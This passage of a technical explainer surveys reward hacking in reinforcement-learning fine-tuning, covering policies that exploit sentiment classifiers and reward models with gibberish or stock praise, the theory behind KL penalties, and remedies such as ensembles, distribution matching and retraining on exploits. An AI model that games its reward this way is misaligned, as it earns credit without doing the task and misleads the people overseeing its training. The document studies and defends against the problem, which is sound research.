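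Their results also show that rescoring is more useful for answers from an attacking policy than for ordinary ones. The correlation between the disagreement measure and quality was −0.70 among the attacking policy's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. A small difference between two classifiers' scores for a readable review would mean very little. But if one gave OpenAI's string +8 and the other gave it −2, the high score would be unlikely to come from a pattern that both had learned.

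### Random strings and searched strings

Unfamiliar text does not always get a high score. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) tested random strings on Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The strings averaged −3.42, while GPT-5's answers to the same prompts averaged +17.48, and no string beat the GPT-5 answer to its prompt.

Strings found by reinforcement learning did far better, averaging a score of +33.64 and beating GPT-5's answer 97.6% of the time. In another version, a fixed random shuffle of the vocabulary replaced each token the policy wrote with a different one before the reward model scored the string. The average rose to +43.78, and all 800 strings beat GPT-5's answers. The shuffle probably helped because the policy's tendency to write fluently no longer produced fluent text, so the search started further from ordinary language.

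So unfamiliarity alone does not produce a high score. The reward model gave random strings sensible scores and failed only on strings that a search had picked for their scores. Such errors can be rare and still matter, because a policy needs to reach only one. If only one in a trillion of GPT-2's 10¹¹³ possible strings of 24 tokens were nonsense with a near-certain score, there would still be about 10¹⁰¹ of them.

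OpenAI's classifier may score "These These These" quite differently from most gibberish. Its average score for random strings could be close to even odds or lean negative. Ziegler and colleagues don't report this average. It would be one of the most useful figures to add, because a classifier that rated most gibberish as positive would have a general bias, not just a few exploitable errors.

### The low end of a scorer

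When a sign error at OpenAI pushed a policy's output to the bottom of a reward model's scale, the policy produced coherent text with the explicit content that the labelers' instructions ruled out. Ziegler and colleagues describe it as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". In this case, the extreme of the scale seems to have matched something the trainers meant.

The KL penalty kept the search in that run to fairly fluent text. The reward model had learned from fluent continuations, so its low scores were reliable there. Without the penalty, the lowest-scoring text could have been nonsense too. In tests by Christian and colleagues, the tokens that the 3-billion-parameter model ranked lowest were mostly fragments of computer code, such as ".assertFalse". When they searched for the longer answers that the 2-billion-parameter model scored lowest, they also found strings of code. Low scores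 are therefore no more trustworthy than high scores once the search leaves ordinary language.

The comparison is limited because the sign error involved a reward model trained on human choices, not the product-review classifier. Recognising explicit text also takes little understanding, since a list of explicit words would catch much of it. The incident shows that the reward model's scores for fluent text followed the instructions, but not whether those scores depended on meaning or vocabulary.

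### A shallow concept or a failure outside the training range

The repeated words that make sense suggest that the classifier learned a shallow concept of sentiment. A classifier that had learned the vocabulary of satisfied customers would be likely to reward "love this" and "easily". The string containing them also scored well after three unrelated passages from novels, so about a dozen tokens outweighed whatever the passages contained. Experiments on other classifiers make this plausible, since "nobody" could override the meaning of a sentence and three irrelevant words could override a favourable review. Scorers also make mistakes about fluent text, so gibberish can't explain all their errors. One reward model apparently led a policy to end every story at a wedding party, and human raters often saw nothing toxic in detoxified text that still scored as toxic.

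The nonsense words suggest that the classifier fails on text outside its training range. "Prisinglyprisingly" is not a sign of satisfaction in any review, so the theory that the classifier simply rewards favourable words has to treat it as an exception. The Sudoku scorer wrongly accepted 1 invalid grid in 1,000 within its range and 659 in 1,000 outside it, which shows that errors outside the range reveal little about accuracy within it. Reward models with billions of parameters can match "LOVE" to a question about the greatest thing and "despair" to one about the worst, yet they still give high scores to nonsense. This would be hard to explain if the only problem were a crude measure of what is good.

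Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a concept. Someone who understands what "positive" means can see that a meaningless string expresses no opinion, without ever having seen one labeled. By this standard, failing on gibberish is evidence of a shallow concept, whatever the cause. But OpenAI's classifier had the narrower task of separating favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, with no label for text that is neither. That task defines no correct score for gibberish, so no score the classifier gives it counts as an error.

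The narrower standard seems fairer for judging what the classifier learned about reviews, but the broader one is more useful when the classifier supplies a reward, because a policy can write anything. Even then, the gibberish is a poor guide to what the classifier would reward in readable text. The readable text from the policy trained with a KL penalty is better evidence, because its customer-style praise suggests a modest difference in meaning that nobody could have inferred from "These These These".

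## How degenerate text is prevented, and what stays wrong with the classifier

Most remedies for degenerate text do not change the classifier. They make the policy less likely to produce texts that the classifier misjudges, but any such text it does produce still receives the reward. To remove that reward, researchers have to improve the classifier, and they have only partly succeeded.

### When the KL penalty gives no protection

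The KL penalty penalizes texts that are improbable under the original model. According to Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), this penalty can fail completely if the scorer makes extreme errors often enough. They write a text's score as U = V + X, where V is the text's true quality and X is the scorer's error. Their result depends on whether the scores are heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

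Suppose the scores of the reference model's texts are heavy-tailed with a finite average. Then for any reward, however high, and any limit on the divergence, however small, some policy earns more than that reward within that limit. The proof constructs a policy that gives a small total probability, c/t, to texts with scores above t and otherwise writes like the reference model. This raises the average score by at least about c, and the divergence is roughly

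$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}$$

where Pr(U > t) is the reference model's chance of scoring above t. The table shows the divergence for c = 10 with two made-up distributions:

| t | Policy's probability of a score above t | Divergence if Pr(U > t) = 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | Divergence if Pr(U > t) = e^(−t) (light-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.16 nats | 9.95 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

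With heavy tails, the KL divergence needed for the same gain in reward approaches zero as t grows. In the second row, 99,999 out of 100,000 of the policy's texts are like the reference model's, so if true quality is light-tailed, their average quality is no better than the reference model's. In the earlier formula for the best policy, Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's texts. With heavy tails, that average is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists.

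The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. A text with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ would almost never be sampled, and Kwa and colleagues themselves expect that both the reward and the divergence would usually grow. When texts have limited length, their scores also have a maximum, so the scores can resemble a heavy-tailed distribution only over some range. Scores from OpenAI's product-review classifier seem to level off at about +8, and the gibberish came from runs without the penalty, so heavy tails are not needed to explain "These These These".

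Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light ones. The clearest case was the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat, which were close to a normal distribution. The best string from a direct search for high scores got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's own texts. Using that string 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and only about 0.02 points of reward. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and reinforcement learning later found gibberish that a different reward model scored far above GPT-5's answers.

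Light tails don't guarantee good results either. Kwa and colleagues proved that true quality grows without limit as β shrinks if quality and error are both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the two are independent. Real scorers probably violate independence, because their errors tend to be larger on some kinds of text than on others. In one of the paper's examples, quality has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary texts, those with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The scorer is unbiased at every level of quality. Yet about one in two million texts is an ordinary text that scores above 10 because of a large error, while only about one in 10²³ has a quality above 10, so selecting for very high scores almost always gives ordinary texts.

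The penalty's effect also depends on the quality of the reference model. Ramamurthy and colleagues, who developed the RL4LMs library, found this on two tasks their starting model did badly: writing a sentence from a list of concepts and describing a table. The penalty kept the policy close to a model that could not do the task, and the policy learned to copy parts of the prompt. Training the model on human-written examples first, and using that version as the reference, reduced the copying.

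### A stronger penalty and neutral summaries

A stronger penalty should make a policy write more like the reference model. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, a preprint from August, report a side effect that would be awkward for anyone training on sentiment: it makes summaries emotionally flat. They trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using PPO and a reward model. A separate classifier then scored the summaries' sentiment. The variance of those scores is low if most summaries are about equally neutral:

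| Model | Sentiment variance | Change from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.210 | – |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO, β = 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO, β = 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |

The direction of this trend is hard to believe. As β rises, the best policy approaches the reference model, so the variance should move back towards 0.210, but it moves further away. Krasitskii and colleagues explain the trend by calling neutral words a "low-risk" choice, but the penalty is lowest when the policy keeps the reference model's own wording, including its emotional words.

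Other parts of the preprint are also inconsistent. It attributes about 82% of the suppression of emotional words to the penalty, but in its table 82% is the negative share of the penalty's own effect. The corresponding shares for the reward model and for PPO's limit on updates are 58% and 75%, so these figures do not divide the total suppression among the three causes. The text also describes newly worded summaries as the most flattened, but their variance is 0.208, higher than that of summaries copied from the source and almost the same as the reference model's. The preprint gives only one figure for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs.

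The human ratings are more convincing. Three people compared 50 pairs of summaries, rating the reference model's 3.4 for expressiveness and the PPO model's 2.1. Training may well have made the summaries more neutral, but the evidence that the penalty caused this is poor. The reward model is at least as likely a cause, since people who judge summaries may prefer a sober tone.

Krasitskii and colleagues propose weakening the penalty on emotional words by 30% to 50%. This would be a bad idea if a sentiment classifier scored the text, because those are the words the policy is most likely to overuse.

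### Matching a distribution

Distribution matching trains the policy to match a target distribution of texts instead of maximizing a score. For positive sentiment, Korbak and colleagues took GPT-2's own distribution and kept only the texts that a classifier labels positive, in their original proportions. In the three-text example, this target gives the positive text a probability of almost 100% and gibberish a probability of 10⁻²⁹. The higher score of gibberish doesn't raise its probability, because the classifier's label only determines whether a text is included.

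Training then minimises the KL divergence from the target to the policy, the reverse of the direction in the KL penalty. This divergence is large if the policy rarely writes texts that are common in the target, so it discourages collapse. Each text the policy writes gets a push in proportion to

$$\frac{P(x)}{\pi(x)} - Z$$

where P(x) is the text's probability under GPT-2 if the classifier labels it positive and zero otherwise, and Z is the sum of P over all texts. In the example, Z is 0.1. If the policy writes the positive text half the time, the push on it is 0.1/0.5 − 0.1 = +0.1. If it writes gibberish half the time, the push on that is almost exactly −0.1. The more often the policy repeats a text, the smaller that text's push becomes.

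Korbak and colleagues compared this with REINFORCE and with OpenAI's method of PPO plus a KL penalty. The smallest GPT-2 wrote texts of 40 tokens, about 2.3 million of them per run:

| Method | Labeled positive | Divergence from GPT-2 (nats) | Distinct word pairs within a text | Similarity between texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 17% | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| REINFORCE | 100% | 80.1 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
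| PPO with KL penalty | 98% | 6.0 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Distribution matching | 60% | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

REINFORCE produced text like "Beautis is stunningly, charm, charm, charm", with "charm" repeated to the end. That exact text appeared 87 times in 10,000 samples, and other samples repeated "dance" instead. When the goal was negative sentiment, REINFORCE produced "the evil poor evil annoying evil". The share of distinct word pairs was still 0.96, slightly higher than GPT-2's, so this kind of repetition measure can miss incoherent text.

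The run with the KL penalty looks fine in the table, and four of its five printed samples are ordinary cheerful text. The fifth, which appeared 992 times in 10,000 samples, is a newspaper's subscription notice that begins "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" The notice is fluent and friendly, and GPT-2 had probably seen others like it often on web pages. If GPT-2 wrote it once in 100,000 texts, the tuned model could write it 10% of the time and add only about 0.9 nats to the divergence.

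The controller may have contributed to this. Since 17% of GPT-2's texts were positive, a policy could write only positive texts at a divergence of log(1/0.17), or 1.8 nats. The controller's target was 6 nats, and it kept lowering β while the policy was below that. The policy could therefore diverge by about 4 more nats, including by repeating favoured text.

None of the five printed samples from distribution matching appeared more than once, but the method was much less effective at producing positive text. With a divergence of 1.9 nats, it could in principle have made nearly 100% of its text positive, so training had evidently not found the target. Distribution matching keeps the policy from concentrating on text the classifier mislabels, but it doesn't correct the classifier's errors. The classifier labeled a dry remark about the importance of knowledge in astronomy and medicine as positive,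 and the target includes such text as often as GPT-2 produces it.

### Masking unlikely tokens

Nonsense contains tokens that a language model would rarely choose, so another remedy is to prevent the policy from choosing them. Ramamurthy and colleagues did this with NLPO (Natural Language Policy Optimization), an extension of PPO. At each position, the program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90% and gives all others a probability of zero. If the options are "good" at 60%, "fine" at 25%, "dull" at 10% and thousands of others sharing 5%, only the first three remain. The probabilities come from a copy of the policy that the program updates periodically during training.

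On the film-review task, masking made little difference:

| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| NLPO with KL penalty | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| PPO without penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO without penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

The mask cannot replace the penalty. Stock phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie" pass through it because they consist of common words. The mask is also refreshed from the policy, so once training has made a word more likely, the next refresh keeps it in the permitted set. This means the mask slows the drift but sets no fixed limit to it. A mask based on the frozen reference model would set such a limit, but it would also rule out useful words to which that model assigns low probability.

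Stricter masks kept the text closer to GPT-2's. With a threshold of 50%, perplexity was 32.4, almost the same as GPT-2's 32.2, but the sentiment score reached only 0.588. When Ramamurthy and colleagues stopped discounting the reward for earlier tokens, NLPO's perplexity rose to 43.7, higher than PPO's 41.0.

### Bounded and reshaped rewards

A bounded reward limits how much a policy can gain from an extreme score. In the three-text example, gibberish scores 4 points higher than the positive text if the reward is log odds, but only 0.018 higher if it is probability. This lowers the value of β below which gibberish wins from 0.06 to about 0.00026. The policy writes the positive text 86% of the time when β is 1 with log odds, or 0.12 with probability. Between that value and the point where gibberish wins, β can vary by a factor of about 17 with log odds and about 450 with probability, so a bounded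 reward makes β much easier to choose.

Without a penalty, though, bounding the reward does not prevent degenerate text. In Korbak and colleagues' REINFORCE run, the reward was 1 if the classifier labeled a text positive and 0 otherwise. An ordinary cheerful sentence earned as much as "charm, charm, charm", but the policy still ended up producing gibberish. Such strings probably earn the reward more reliably, because the policy samples each token at random. One wrong word can turn a cheerful sentence into a complaint, while a text with thirty copies of "charm" stays positive whichever token comes next.

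Bounding a reward can also distort it when its extreme values are accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades shares. If its profits are clipped to a fixed range, a ruinous loss may lower its reward no more than a large one does. Sentiment has no obvious equivalent, so this objection matters little for a sentiment classifier.

Researchers can also add rules for known faults, like the penalty for repeated notes that Jaques and colleagues used in their music experiments. A rule works only for the fault and the kind of text it was written for. For example, OpenAI's program gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern describes adapting the program to melodies in ABC notation, a text format that rarely contains full stops. Every melody therefore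 scored −1, and because none scored above the average, the policy had nothing to learn from.

### Several scorers at once

Combining several classifiers should expose some of their errors if they make different mistakes. The reward can be the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Using the lowest score, gibberish that five classifiers score at +8, +7, +3, +1 and −2 gets a reward of −2, while a review that they all score between 3 and 4 gets at least 3.

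Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both versions in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. In their tests, the groups reduced overoptimization in PPO, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that groups help more if the scorers start from separately pretrained language models, but that some exploits survive because every scorer makes the same mistake. For example, five classifiers trained on the same Amazon reviews would all learn to associate "easily" with satisfied customers.

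Even if the classifiers' errors were fully independent, there are so many possible strings that some nonsense would still fool all of them. Suppose one string in a trillion is nonsense that fools a given classifier. One in 10⁶⁰ would then fool all five classifiers in a group, which still leaves about 10⁵³ of GPT-2's 10¹¹³ strings of 24 tokens. The main practical benefit of using a group is that these strings would be much harder for training to find. A group also corrects some of its members' errors, but only where they disagree.

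### Larger scorers and the overoptimization curve

Larger scorers let training go further before quality declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, and then trained policies on the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising during training, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score approximately followed

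$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)}$$

where a and b are fitted constants. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). With made-up values of a = 2 and b = 1, quality peaks at a divergence of 7.4 nats and is back at its starting level at about 55. Larger reward models had a smaller b. Reducing b to 0.8 moves the peak to about 20 nats and raises it from 2.7 to 3.6.

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not improve the large model's score at a given divergence. In their runs, the penalty worked much like stopping training earlier. They cautioned that this result could depend on their settings, but it fits the view that the penalty limits the policy's movement without making the scorer more accurate. They judged quality with the large reward model, so any error it shared with the smaller ones would not appear in the curves.

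These curves seem to conflict with the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, who proved that such a decline cannot happen if tails are light and error is independent of quality, and who found light tails in open reward models. They think the results differ because error and quality are not independent, since texts with large errors are often bad. They also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

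Later work has not found a reward model size at which exploits disappear. Bukharin and colleagues' attacks usually worked even against a reward model with 340 billion parameters. More training data helped only slightly in the film-review task. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a classifier on a tenth of the data and used it as the reward for PPO. The sentiment score, measured with the classifier trained on all the data, fell from 0.602 to 0.598, and perplexity rose from 33.8 to 35.9. The KL penalty was in place, so the policy had little chance to exploit the weaker classifier.

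### Retraining on the policy's own text

The most direct way to correct a scorer is to retrain it on people's judgements of the policy's latest output, as OpenAI did in its runs with online data collection. The retrained scorer no longer gives high scores to exploits that people reject. OpenAI kept the KL penalty in those runs, so they do not show what retraining can do alone.

The process can be slow, as it was in Gwern's music project. Between November 2019 and January 2020, Gwern collected about 7,400 ratings of melodies and poems over 23 rounds of training and rating. Gwern expected a reward model to learn quickly that repeating a token twenty times in a row is bad, and the trained policy's music did seem less repetitive. But the reward model remained easy to fool, and by Gwern's account the policy found slightly different exploits after each round of corrections.

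In a final blind test, Gwern preferred the trained policy's samples in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44% (the essay says 46%). The sampling error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the test found no improvement. Gwern mainly blames the small number of ratings. The policy also wrote whole pieces of up to 256 tokens, compared with OpenAI's 24, which leaves far more room for exploits and makes each rating less informative.

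Exploits may recur because the scorer learns too narrowly from each correction. A classifier trained to reject "easily easily easily" may learn only that this word should not be repeated, and still give "perfectly perfectly perfectly" a high score. Retraining works well only if the scorer learns the general lesson, which takes varied examples. Bukharin and colleagues collected such examples by training policies to attack the reward model, then added the successful attacks to its training data as answers to reject. This made the reward model more robust, and policies trained on it did better.

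Gwern also suggests dropping the policy and adjusting the text directly to raise the reward model's score. This would probably find the reward model's errors even faster, judging by the results of direct searches against other scorers. The method could work well for collecting retraining examples but poorly for writing music.

A simpler correction for a product-review classifier could be to add a third label, alongside favourable and unfavourable, for text that makes no sense. Random strings would be easy to collect as training examples but would not be enough, because the exploits are strings selected for high scores. The examples would also have to include the policy's own gibberish, probably collected over several rounds.

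### Why training on checkable answers can drop the penalty

Since 2025, some developers have weakened or dropped the KL penalty when training models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, omits the penalty because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from where it started. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a rule for checking answers stays valid however far the model moves. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory needed for the reference model.

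The KL penalty can also hinder learning. In a small experiment, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) trained a GPT-2 with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits and write out each step, then used reinforcement learning to extend this to eight digits. Most steps were the same as before, but at a few tokens the model tended to treat the number as if it were shorter, and one such mistake nearly always made the answer wrong. With the ordinary penalty, the policy often learned the right token and then moved back towards its original error.

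Vassoyan and colleagues kept the penalty, despite their paper's title, but multiplied it at each token by the original model's confidence, a number between 0 and 1, raised to a fixed power. If the confidence is 0.99 at an ordinary token and 0.86 at a critical one, a power of 10 gives weights of 0.90 and 0.22. The policy can then move away from the original model where that model is less confident, and stays close to it elsewhere. The model learned eight-digit addition considerably better with this weighted penalty. The experiment used one small model on one task, so it illustrates the reasoning behind a weaker penalty but provides little evidence about large models.

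The argument does not carry over to a sentiment classifier. A program that checks sums gives "These These These" a reward of 0, even if the policy has never written anything like it. A learned scorer is reliable only for texts similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy's output close to such texts. Vassoyan and colleagues' version of the penalty could even be harmful here. A language model's predictions are often uncertain for adjectives and adverbs, so the penalty would be weakest where a policy can most easily insert a trigger word.

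With checkable rewards, the program usually checks only the final answer, so the steps before it can become hard to read without any loss of reward. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, a model it trained mainly on checkable problems, mixed languages in its reasoning. The company added a reward for keeping to one language.
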